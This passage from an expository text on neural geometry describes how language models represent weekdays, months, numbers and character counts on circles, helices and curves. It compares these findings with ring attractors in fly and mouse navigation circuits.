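Persistent homology is less prone to this error if the data retain enough dimensions. The ends of the horseshoe stay apart, so a loop appears only once r is large enough to bridge the gap, and its bar is short. Gardner's control, which shifts each cell's spikes separately, also guards against loops that come from smoothing alone, but not against a drift that all the cells share, because the shifts remove that drift only from the control data. Plotting the decoded angle against time can distinguish such a drift from a ring. A foraging mouse turns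 through the full circle many times in half an hour, in both directions, whereas a steady drift passes along the horseshoe once.

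## Circles and curves in the activations of language models

Researchers can see all of a language model's activations, whereas neuroscientists may see only a few dozen cells out of thousands. But the residual stream at a single token adds many features together in the same few thousand coordinates, so a circle of weekdays can be present without showing in a plot of the whole stream. Engels and colleagues had to separate the circles of weekdays and months from the other features to find them.

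### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

They did this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary directions, and the a's are non-negative weights. Training reduces the error of this sum and penalises using many directions at once. The team trained autoencoders on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each autoencoder had 65,536 directions and learned from over a billion tokens of text. For GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the team used autoencoders that another researcher had trained.

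People who use these tools usually hope that each direction will represent one concept, but a circle needs at least two directions to span its plane. With only two, most points on the circle use both, which the penalty discourages. The penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns many directions spread around the circle, so that each point needs only the nearest few. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained an autoencoder with ten directions on points from a plain circle. A circular feature in a language model should therefore appear as a group of similar dictionary directions.

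To find such groups in Mistral, the team linked each direction to the two most similar to it, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and kept the connected pieces, which gave roughly 2,700 groups. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components of the result. In GPT-2, three separate groups placed the weekdays, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Mistral also had circles for weekdays and months, with a patch for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and one for "winter" between December and January.

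The circles usually lay in the second and third components. The first component tracked the group's overall activity, which set the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Head-direction cell activity in non-REM sleep formed a cone for a similar reason.

This search depended heavily on people looking at plots. The team inspected about 500 of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 of those in Mistral. In Mistral, they found nothing else that was both interesting and clearly two-dimensional. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether the grouping misses them, or whether people fail to recognise them.

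### One feature or two

Two separate features can also fill a plane. For example, a model could store a place's latitude and longitude as two independent quantities that occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of its plane splits it into simpler parts. These parts may be statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, as when a model gives each breed of dog its own direction.

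They measured independence by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. They calculated it for 1,000 rotations of the plane and kept the lowest value. For points on a circle, mutual information is high at every rotation because one coordinate nearly determines the other. If the cosine is 0.6, for example, the sine can only be 0.8 or −0.8.

The test for mixtures measures the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band across the plane. If two features are never active together and each accounts for half of the points, the points lie on two lines, and a band along either line holds half of them. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, a band of the same width holds at most about 22% of them.

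When the team combined the two measures into one score for GPT-2's 1,000 groups, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining them moved the months down to 105th. The scores therefore help shorten the list of groups to inspect by hand, but they do not identify circles. Unlike persistent homology, neither measure tests for a loop, so other shapes can score well if their two coordinates depend on each other.

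### Adding days and months

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them addition problems written in words, such as "Two days from Monday is". They combined the seven starting days with durations of one to seven days to make 49 prompts, and did the same with months to make 144. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right day or month a higher score than any other day or month.

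| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do the sums even though it has the circles. The other two models did no better than guessing when the same problem was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

Mistral and Llama make different errors. Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early. A noisy position on a circle would lead a model to confuse neighbouring months, but its answers should be late as often as early, so Mistral may instead be miscounting, for example by counting the starting month as the first. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, regardless of the sum, which does not look like the effect of a noisy position on a circle either.

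The team then changed the activation's position on the circle. They reduced the activations at the starting day's token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map each day to its point on the weekday circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they set the activation's position on this circle to Friday's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. They ran 294 such tests for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model, and measured how far the scores moved from the original answer towards the new one.

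In early layers, changing the circle alone had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually had more effect than replacing all five components, but that comparison was uneven because the five-component test left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day. The effect faded at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

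These results show that two coordinates on a circle are enough for the model to determine the starting day. Because the team replaced the rest of the activation with its average, the results do not show that the model depends on the circle when the rest is intact.

The team also moved the point off the circle, trying 2,100 positions in layer 5 of Mistral at 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. The model's answer depended on the angle, so the day is encoded by the point's direction from the centre rather than its exact position.

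The probe had learned its circle from the arithmetic prompts, so the team also tested the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in ordinary text. In layer 8, moving the day within this plane shifted the scores by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the original probe. When the team applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the original probe had almost no effect, while the one from the autoencoder's plane shifted the scores by 2.32. The autoencoder's plane may therefore be closer to a feature that persists through the layers, and the original probe may partly reflect details of layer 8.

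The leading principal components showed no circle for the answer to the sum, so the team subtracted everything in Mistral's activations that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days. The remainder formed a clear circle of answers at the last token in layer 25. MLPs compute the answer there, possibly by a method like the clock or the pizza, but the team did not isolate the computation.

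Engels and colleagues also found that adding "very early" or "very late" moved a weekday towards the day before or after, which suggested a continuous circle of time. But Gupta and colleagues later found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. Later work also qualifies the findings on arithmetic. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does for ordinary numbers.

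### Numbers on a helix

Those periods match the way people write numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found them by giving the language model GPT-J each whole number up to about 360 and applying a Fourier transform to the residual stream after its first layer. The strongest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. For numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line, and it jumped abruptly at 100. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and

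cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

If the representation of numbers had only one period, T, it would be a helix that turns once every T numbers and climbs steadily. Because it has four periods, it combines four circles, one for each period, with a single shared line along which the numbers increase. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix.

The circle with period 10 distinguishes neighbouring numbers, and the circle with period 100 distinguishes numbers that end in the same digit. For example, on the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252°, the same place as 47, while 38 is 36° further on. On the circle with period 100, 37 and 47 are 36° apart, but 37 and 38 are only 3.6° apart.

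Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. The peak at period 2 disappeared when the analysis included one more number, although later tests showed that this period matters. They chose period 100 both because its component was large and because people count in base ten.

A curve with nine terms can fit many patterns, so "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also tests whether the fitted helix preserves the information GPT-J uses to add. The test runs GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaces the activation at that number's token with the helix value for the right number, and measures how much the score of the right answer rises. The paper compares the helix with the real activation, the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial in the first number. The table gives the largest rise at any layer for each.

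| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

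For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than the principal components did, even though they capture more of the variance by construction. The circles alone did nearly as well, so the line contributes little to addition. The principal components did better on three of the other tasks, which suggests that numbers have some structure that the helix leaves out.

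Several checks make overfitting unlikely. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to numbers that do not end in 3, the missing numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix from the residual stream hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

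They also tested whether a line alone would be enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 that explained 99.7% of the variance, and did sums by adding positions along it. For answers up to 100, this gave the right number less than 20% of the time, while the model itself was right over 80% of the time. When the model gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. These errors fit a code in which the last digit has its own circle and the tens are less certain.

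Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add using a form of the clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of a and b to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b carried more of the useful information than 27 principal components. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication that a clock requires. Finding a helix for the answer also doesn't show which method a model uses, since the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained both produce a wave in a + b. The evidence was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J. Llama's MLPs have an extra multiplication built in, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods.

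The linear part may matter more when a task depends on order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined digits, months and size words in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that each set lay roughly in order along a line. The order was cleanest for sizes, which have a smallest and a largest, and least clean for months, which repeat. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a Qwen model compares two numbers using linear representations, even though curved ones are also present. An easily visible curve may therefore play no part in a particular task.

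### Counting characters in a line

Some text has a fixed line width, so a model that predicts it must also predict the line breaks. Suppose the limit is 40 characters and the current line reads "Four score and seven years ago our". This line has 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", needs eight more with its space, so the line has to break. Predicting this is hard for a language model because its tokens do not come with character counts. It has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last line break, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

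In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

A dictionary of 10 million features, trained by a method related to sparse autoencoders, contained ten features that followed the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a limited range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two features were active at once. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

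They then averaged the residual stream after the first layers for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these points. In the first three components, the points formed a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three they formed a more complicated one. The ten features alone reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, much as a few straight pieces can approximate a bend.

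A linear probe alone would have missed the curve and could have suggested that the count lies along a single line. It predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, because some direction through the curve rises with the count. The probe does not capture the other five dimensions, which help to keep nearby counts apart. If all 150 counts were on one line with enough space between neighbours, the largest would need a very large activation.

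The curve also ripples, so the representations of two counts that are far apart can be more similar than those of two counts a moderate distance apart. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to packing many distinguishable points into few dimensions.

The team tested whether the model uses the six dimensions by removing them at one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They compared this with removing random directions. In a finer test, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and swapped in the average activation for other character counts, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The inserted values were averages of real activations, which avoids the worst problem with oversized steering vectors, but an average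 over many texts is not the activation of any one text.

### Sensing the end of the line

The model's activations at line-break tokens lie along a second curve, which represents the width of the line that has just ended. An attention head scores an earlier token by transforming the current token into one vector and the earlier token into another, and taking their dot product. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that compare the two curves this way. The heads' weights twist the count curve against the width curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width.

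A plain circle shows why this works. Put a width k at the angle wk, and let the head turn a count i through an extra angle wε, where ε is a fixed number of characters. The dot product is then

cos(w(i + ε − k))

This score is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width, provided w is small enough that the range of counts goes round the circle no more than once. It has the same form as the score in the modular-addition networks, with the fixed offset ε in place of the second number. If each count were represented by a single number, the head would only multiply i by k, and the product would keep growing with both instead of peaking near the end of the line.

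One of the three heads that the team examined in one layer gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one head is not enough to separate every distance. The other two heads have different offsets, so their outputs change most over other ranges, and the sum of all three outputs separates every distance. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the number of characters remaining. Removing these two dimensions again mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. By changing the value encoded in them, the team could control whether the model broke the line before a word that needed ten characters.

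The model's last layers represent the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The errors come partly from using only three dimensions and partly from wrong guesses about the next word.

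The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head in the first layer makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

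Knowing which heads mattered, the team found a way to disrupt the model's prediction of line breaks. Some of these heads also attend to the string @@, which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When the team inserted @@ into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model became less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones were usually also connected with code, and they tended to draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

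### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. On a narrow track, each place cell fires over one stretch, and together the cells cover the whole length. The ten features cover the line of text in the same way. They also compare the features for remaining characters to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. In both cases, different units are tuned to different distances. The count features also have wider ranges at larger counts, as biological representations of number do.

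These similarities are between tuning curves, and they may come partly from the method used to find the features. A place cell is a physical neuron, while each count feature is a direction that a separate network learned in order to describe the model's activations with few terms. Engels and colleagues got overlapping features from a plain circle of points that involved no place code, so a sparse dictionary would probably divide almost any smooth curve in the same way.

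Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, which would be surprising if the divisions were arbitrary. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the first range and that the others follow from it. The division is therefore a stable property of the curve, but this does not show that the model itself works with ten separate units. They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and they call the biological parallels suggestive and the analogies imperfect.

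They also say they do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when the next word has several tokens. They could describe the curve because they knew which variable to plot. Their early attempts with probes failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, and the dictionary features led them to the right ones. They have no general way to find the curve for a concept with no obvious numerical scale.

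### An interval instead of a ring

A character count runs from the start of the line to the limit, so it is not circular. The count curve still resembles a ring manifold in that it is one-dimensional, nearby counts have similar activity, and each feature responds to a limited range of counts. The twisting heads also need a matrix that slides the curve along itself, as a rotation does for a circle.

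A circle has exact translation symmetry, but the count curve has it only approximately. The features widen as the count grows, so the step from 20 to 25 characters does not look the same as the step from 120 to 125. Gurnee and colleagues found that sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which is a close match for a curve whose ends don't join. Their simulations of rippled curves used a closed circle to avoid dealing with endpoints.

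Claude's weights are not public, but open models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. In Llama3.1-8B, three components of layer 5 held 97% of the variance, so the curve was simpler than Claude's. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18 across models. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of the line breaks correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 20%, which T-Tech attributes to differences in training data.

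In the first two components, the Llama curve turned at a rate that would complete a circle in about 155 characters. This is close to the width of the wrapped lines, so the apparent period may reflect the range of counts in the data rather than a cycle that the model uses. A plot of these two components alone could easily be mistaken for a ring. According to Todd and colleagues, a third component rises almost steadily with the count, which keeps the two ends of the curve apart.

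Todd and colleagues also tested whether the curve matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three dimensions made line breaks less accurate at every width they tried, while removing three random dimensions did not. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, and its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The curve is therefore necessary for the task, but a cleaner curve does not fully explain the improvement.

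The count also differs from a ring attractor in how it changes over time. Adding up token lengths resembles path integration, since each token moves the position forward by its own length, but the model doesn't need a running total because its attention heads can attend to earlier tokens directly. The second layer refines the first layer's estimate by attending to the tokens again, whereas the bump in a ring attractor becomes cleaner as the network's activity settles.

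### Other ordered quantities

Curves for character counts might be a special case, because text with fixed line widths is common in training data. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied four kinds of ordered quantity: how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python is indented, the row and column of a cell in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number in ordinary text. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they averaged the activations for each value and applied PCA to the averages.

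For bracket depth and table columns, one component explained over 90% of the variance in all three models. Indentation needed two or three components to reach 90%, table rows one to four, and order of magnitude four or five, with no clear order among the values for order of magnitude. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the shape is simplest when the model can read the quantity from the token itself, and more complicated when the quantity depends on several positions or on the meaning of the text.

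The bracket result is weaker evidence for a count curve than it appears. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 pointed in its own direction while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the single component may mostly separate "no brackets open" from everything else. Probes for depth were at least 99% accurate on their training examples but only 53% to 57% accurate on new ones. However, many of the autoencoder features for brackets responded to particular depths, including 15 of the 20 strongest at one layer of the smaller Gemma model.

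Bassi and Tomar then looked for heads that twist these shapes. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after the head transforms them, so a head that leaves the arrangement alone scores 0. For brackets, no head scored above 0.13. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's heads kept the levels roughly in order. For order of magnitude, Qwen's heads also scored highly but scrambled the order. So a high score alone does not show that a head makes the kind of comparison that Gurnee and colleagues found. Bassi and Tomar had no sparse autoencoder for Qwen, so they could not check whether Qwen, which showed the strongest twisting, also has features that cover the range like place cells.

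Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main dimensions between tokens with different values. For indentation in the larger Gemma model, this cut a probe's accuracy from 95% to 28%, while swapping three random dimensions had almost no effect. But unlike Gurnee and colleagues in their work on line breaks, they did not check whether the model's own predictions changed.

Bassi and Tomar found no curve for order of magnitude, but this does not contradict the number helix. They grouped numbers by their power of ten, so 10 and 99 fell into the same group, and averaging over such a group cancels most of the variation in the last digit.

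## Experiments that move the represented value

Engels and colleagues changed a language model's answer by moving an activation to another point on the weekday circle. Seven years earlier, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used a laser to move the bump in a living fly's compass. Both experiments write a new value into a ring, but they support different conclusions because Kim and colleagues could switch off the laser and watch what the circuit did on its own for several seconds. In a transformer, the remaining layers process the altered activation once before the pass ends.

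### Overwriting a fly's heading

The flies beat their wings with their heads fixed in place, inside a curved screen whose picture turned when they tried to turn. Their compass neurons carried two added proteins, one that glows when a neuron is active and one that activates the neuron when strong light hits it. A single laser scanned some lines weakly to record activity and others strongly, at a chosen spot, to activate neurons. The team tracked activity in 16 wedges of the ellipsoid body.

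During tethered flight in darkness, the bump persisted, but its movements had no consistent relation to the fly's turning, perhaps because a tethered fly lacks normal feedback from its halteres, the small organs that sense rotation. Turning signals were therefore unlikely to explain the bump's behavior after a laser pulse.

In 13 flies, the team showed a bright bar to produce a strong bump, then removed the bar and lit one of eight positions for about a second. A new bump grew at the lit position while the old one faded away. When the light stopped, the new bump settled at the height that visual stimuli normally produce, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The light-sensitive protein switches off slowly, but this can hold the bump in place for only about half a second. In flies without this protein, the same pulses did not replace the bump.

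This result covers both parts of the test for a ring attractor. The circuit corrected the disturbance off the ring, since the bump returned to its normal height, but not the disturbance along the ring, since the bump did not return to its old heading. The experiment also helps locate the attractor. Chaudhuri and colleagues could not tell whether the ring in sleeping mice arose in the cells they recorded or elsewhere. In the fly, changing the activity of the compass neurons changed the state of the whole network, so these neurons must be part of the attractor rather than just a display of another circuit's output.

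The old bump could have disappeared because the compass neurons suppress one another, or because a strong bump blocks the sensory input that keeps other neurons active. To find out which, the team lit two positions at once, one at a fixed power of 18.4 milliwatts and the other at 18 powers from 0 to 83 milliwatts. Above some power, the second spot always suppressed the bump at the first. The laser was still driving the first spot directly, so a loss of sensory input would not have this effect, but mutual suppression would. Earlier imaging had shown the bump locking onto one of two competing visual stimuli, which *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists among the key behaviours of a ring attractor. The laser experiment shows that the competition takes place among the compass neurons themselves.

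A simple winner-take-all network, in which every neuron inhibits all the others equally, can also produce a single bump without being a ring attractor. Noise would occasionally make that bump disappear and reappear somewhere unrelated. The flies' bumps mostly drifted to nearby positions instead, which suggests that neighbouring neurons excite each other. This is weaker evidence against short hops than against long random jumps, because each wedge covers 22.5° and the team averaged over three successive images. A bump that hopped between neighbouring wedges could therefore have looked as if it were drifting smoothly.

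### Testing the shape of the inhibition

Kim and colleagues also used the laser to compare two kinds of ring attractor. Their "global" model has cosine-shaped weights, like the ring Noorman and colleagues described. In their "local" model, each neuron excites only its immediate neighbours, and inhibition is the same everywhere.

The two models differ in how hard it should be to start a new bump on the far side of the ring. In a settled cosine ring, a neuron at an angle x from the centre of the bump receives

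c + J₀R + J₁P cos x

When J₁ = 4, the bump is 180° wide, so this input is zero at x = 90°, which means c + J₀R is also zero. At x = 180°, the input is −J₁P, as far below the firing threshold as the peak of the bump is above it. A laser would therefore need more power to start a bump 180° away than 90° away. In the local model, neurons at both distances receive the same inhibition, so the same power should start a bump at either distance.

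The team lit one wedge to fix the bump's position, then switched the light to another wedge either 90° or 180° away. They adjusted the power from trial to trial to find the minimum that made the bump jump. This minimum did not differ significantly between the two distances (p = 0.10). Vivek Jayaraman, who led the laboratory, concludes in *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Singer, 2017) that the network's inhibition "seemed uniform".

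The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that the two thresholds are equal, but a second measurement also favoured the local model. The team estimated the strength of the laser's input from how far the laser raised the bump above its normal height. The input needed for a jump was smaller than the global model predicted and close to the local model's prediction.

Sudden movements of the visual bar gave weaker evidence. The bump tended to slide after short shifts of the bar and jump after long ones. The local model reproduced this pattern more easily, but the global model could too, under different assumptions about variation in the visual input.

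The fly's ring neurons and Delta7 neurons provide both uniform and cosine-shaped inhibition. This is consistent with the laser result, which measures the combined effect of all the pathways between compass neurons. But it means the local model describes the circuit's behavior more accurately than its wiring.

The team also tested whether moving the bump affects the fly's behaviour. They left the bar visible and under the fly's control, and chose moments when the fly had been holding it steady. After the laser moved the bump, the flies turned significantly more than in control periods, and their turns varied more when the bump had moved further. The artificial heading therefore affected behaviour, although these trials do not show that the flies turned by the amount needed to correct it.

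### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. The model could instead have rotated a point on a circle of months. At 30° per month, August is at 240°, and rotating another 180° leads to 60°, which is February.

The model's errors gave a first hint. On a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But Llama was much less accurate when the answer went past the end of the cycle, counting from January, Monday or midnight:

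| Task | Answer within the cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

The questions added as much as two full cycles, so larger numbers may explain part of the gap. Even when the questions added no more than one cycle, most errors were on answers that had to wrap around.

To find where the model combines the two inputs, the team looked for small sets of directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They trained each set so that swapping its values between two prompts changed the model's output in the expected way. If h is the activation in one prompt and h* the activation in another, the swap produces

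h′ = h + R(Rᵀh* − Rᵀh)

where the columns of R are the chosen directions. Everything perpendicular to them stays the same. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month with 93% success and the number of months with 98%. Just after this MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer succeeded 85% of the time. The layer-18 MLP therefore does much of the computation that combines the two inputs. The same change occurred at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8.

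The tasks could still use different methods at that layer, so the team patched activations between them. When they copied the values along the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to say February. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

In the other direction, patching activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such patches gave the expected number, counting answers exactly 100 too high. The patched activations also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15. Both stand for March, so a rotation around a circle of months would have put them at the same point. The team had trained the directions for each task separately, so the directions were not trained to make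 month questions produce numbers.

Patching also showed where some mistakes arise. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its activation from that question into an addition problem produced the correct total, 30. Among month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63% of patches gave the right total. Llama can often add correctly and then fail to convert the total into a month.

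### The code for the sum

The model also represents the number 14 on circles, but their periods match the decimal system instead of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the sine and cosine of the total at every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes without further training, they also found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when the model was given questions about months, weekdays and hours.

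On the circle with period 10, August (8) is at 288° and six is at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the position for a last digit of 4. The circle with period 2 shows that the total is even. The last digit already determines this, but the circle with period 2 separates neighbouring totals more clearly. For example, it puts 14 and 15 opposite each other, while they are only 36° apart on the circle with period 10. To distinguish 14 from 4, and so February from April, the model needs a longer period, such as 20, which puts those two numbers opposite each other.

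To test whether the model uses these circles, the team set their angles to match a chosen total. On average, the answers moved to the chosen month, day or hour. But the team had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and results varied between prompts. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Che and Li identified this weakness in steering with oversized vectors. Patching between tasks gives better evidence because it used values from real prompts.

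The team then traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer-18 MLP, chosen because their outputs lie largely along the answer directions for addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. The remaining errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

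Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically as the total increases, and its output points along the circle with the same period. Llama's MLPs compute two values for each neuron and multiply them. In about 17 of the neurons, on questions about cyclic quantities, one value depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the amount to add. In one neuron, the first value is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Kantamneni and Tegmark had been unable to isolate this kind of multiplication in GPT-J.

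The smallest group has two neurons, both with period 2. One responds to odd totals and the other to even ones. Setting only these two neurons to zero moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as expected if the circle with period 2 helps to separate adjacent numbers.

Weekdays fit this account less well. Patching a weekday question into a sum gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked most consistently when the team treated Saturday as 0. The team has no good explanation for either result. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, the numbers 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to the following Friday, and they have the same positions as 0 to 6 on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But then it is unclear how the model would distinguish Monday (5) from Thursday (15). Removing the 28 neurons does impair weekday answers,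 so the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays even though its numbering is uncertain.

### Where the month circle goes

Using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues, the team found a circle of months at the starting month's token throughout the layers they examined. At the last token, they found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is already present there after layer 18. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle. The patches that produced 14 are therefore stronger evidence against rotation than the failure to find an earlier circle.

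These findings are compatible with the earlier patching experiments by Engels and colleagues. A model can read the starting day from its place on a circle, convert it to a number and add in decimal. Moving the starting day along the circle would then change the answer even though the model doesn't add by rotation. To show that a model does add by rotation, researchers would have to intervene where it combines the starting day with the number of days to add.

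Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They also did not work out how the later layers convert 14 into February.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined the circle of answers that appears in the same model's late layers. They gave Llama all 49 questions that add one to seven days to a weekday, and averaged the last token's activations at layer 28 across questions with the same correct answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, interpolating the points between days.

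They moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along this curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's probabilities for its possible answers. Along the curve, probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and words that are not days sometimes became more likely than any weekday.

The straight line performs badly because it passes near the centre of the weekday circle. On an ideal circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its dot products with the seven days range from −0.22 to 0.20, compared with −0.90 to 1 for a day's own point. No weekday stands out, so the model can more easily predict other words.

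To measure how unnatural each path was, the team drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. At every step, they measured the distance between the steered probabilities p and the nearest point q on this second curve:

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero when p and q are identical. The total was 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for steering along the straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 along the curve and 1.09 along the straight line.

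However, steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation. Some of the straight line's disadvantage could therefore come from losing information about the prompt held in the other components.

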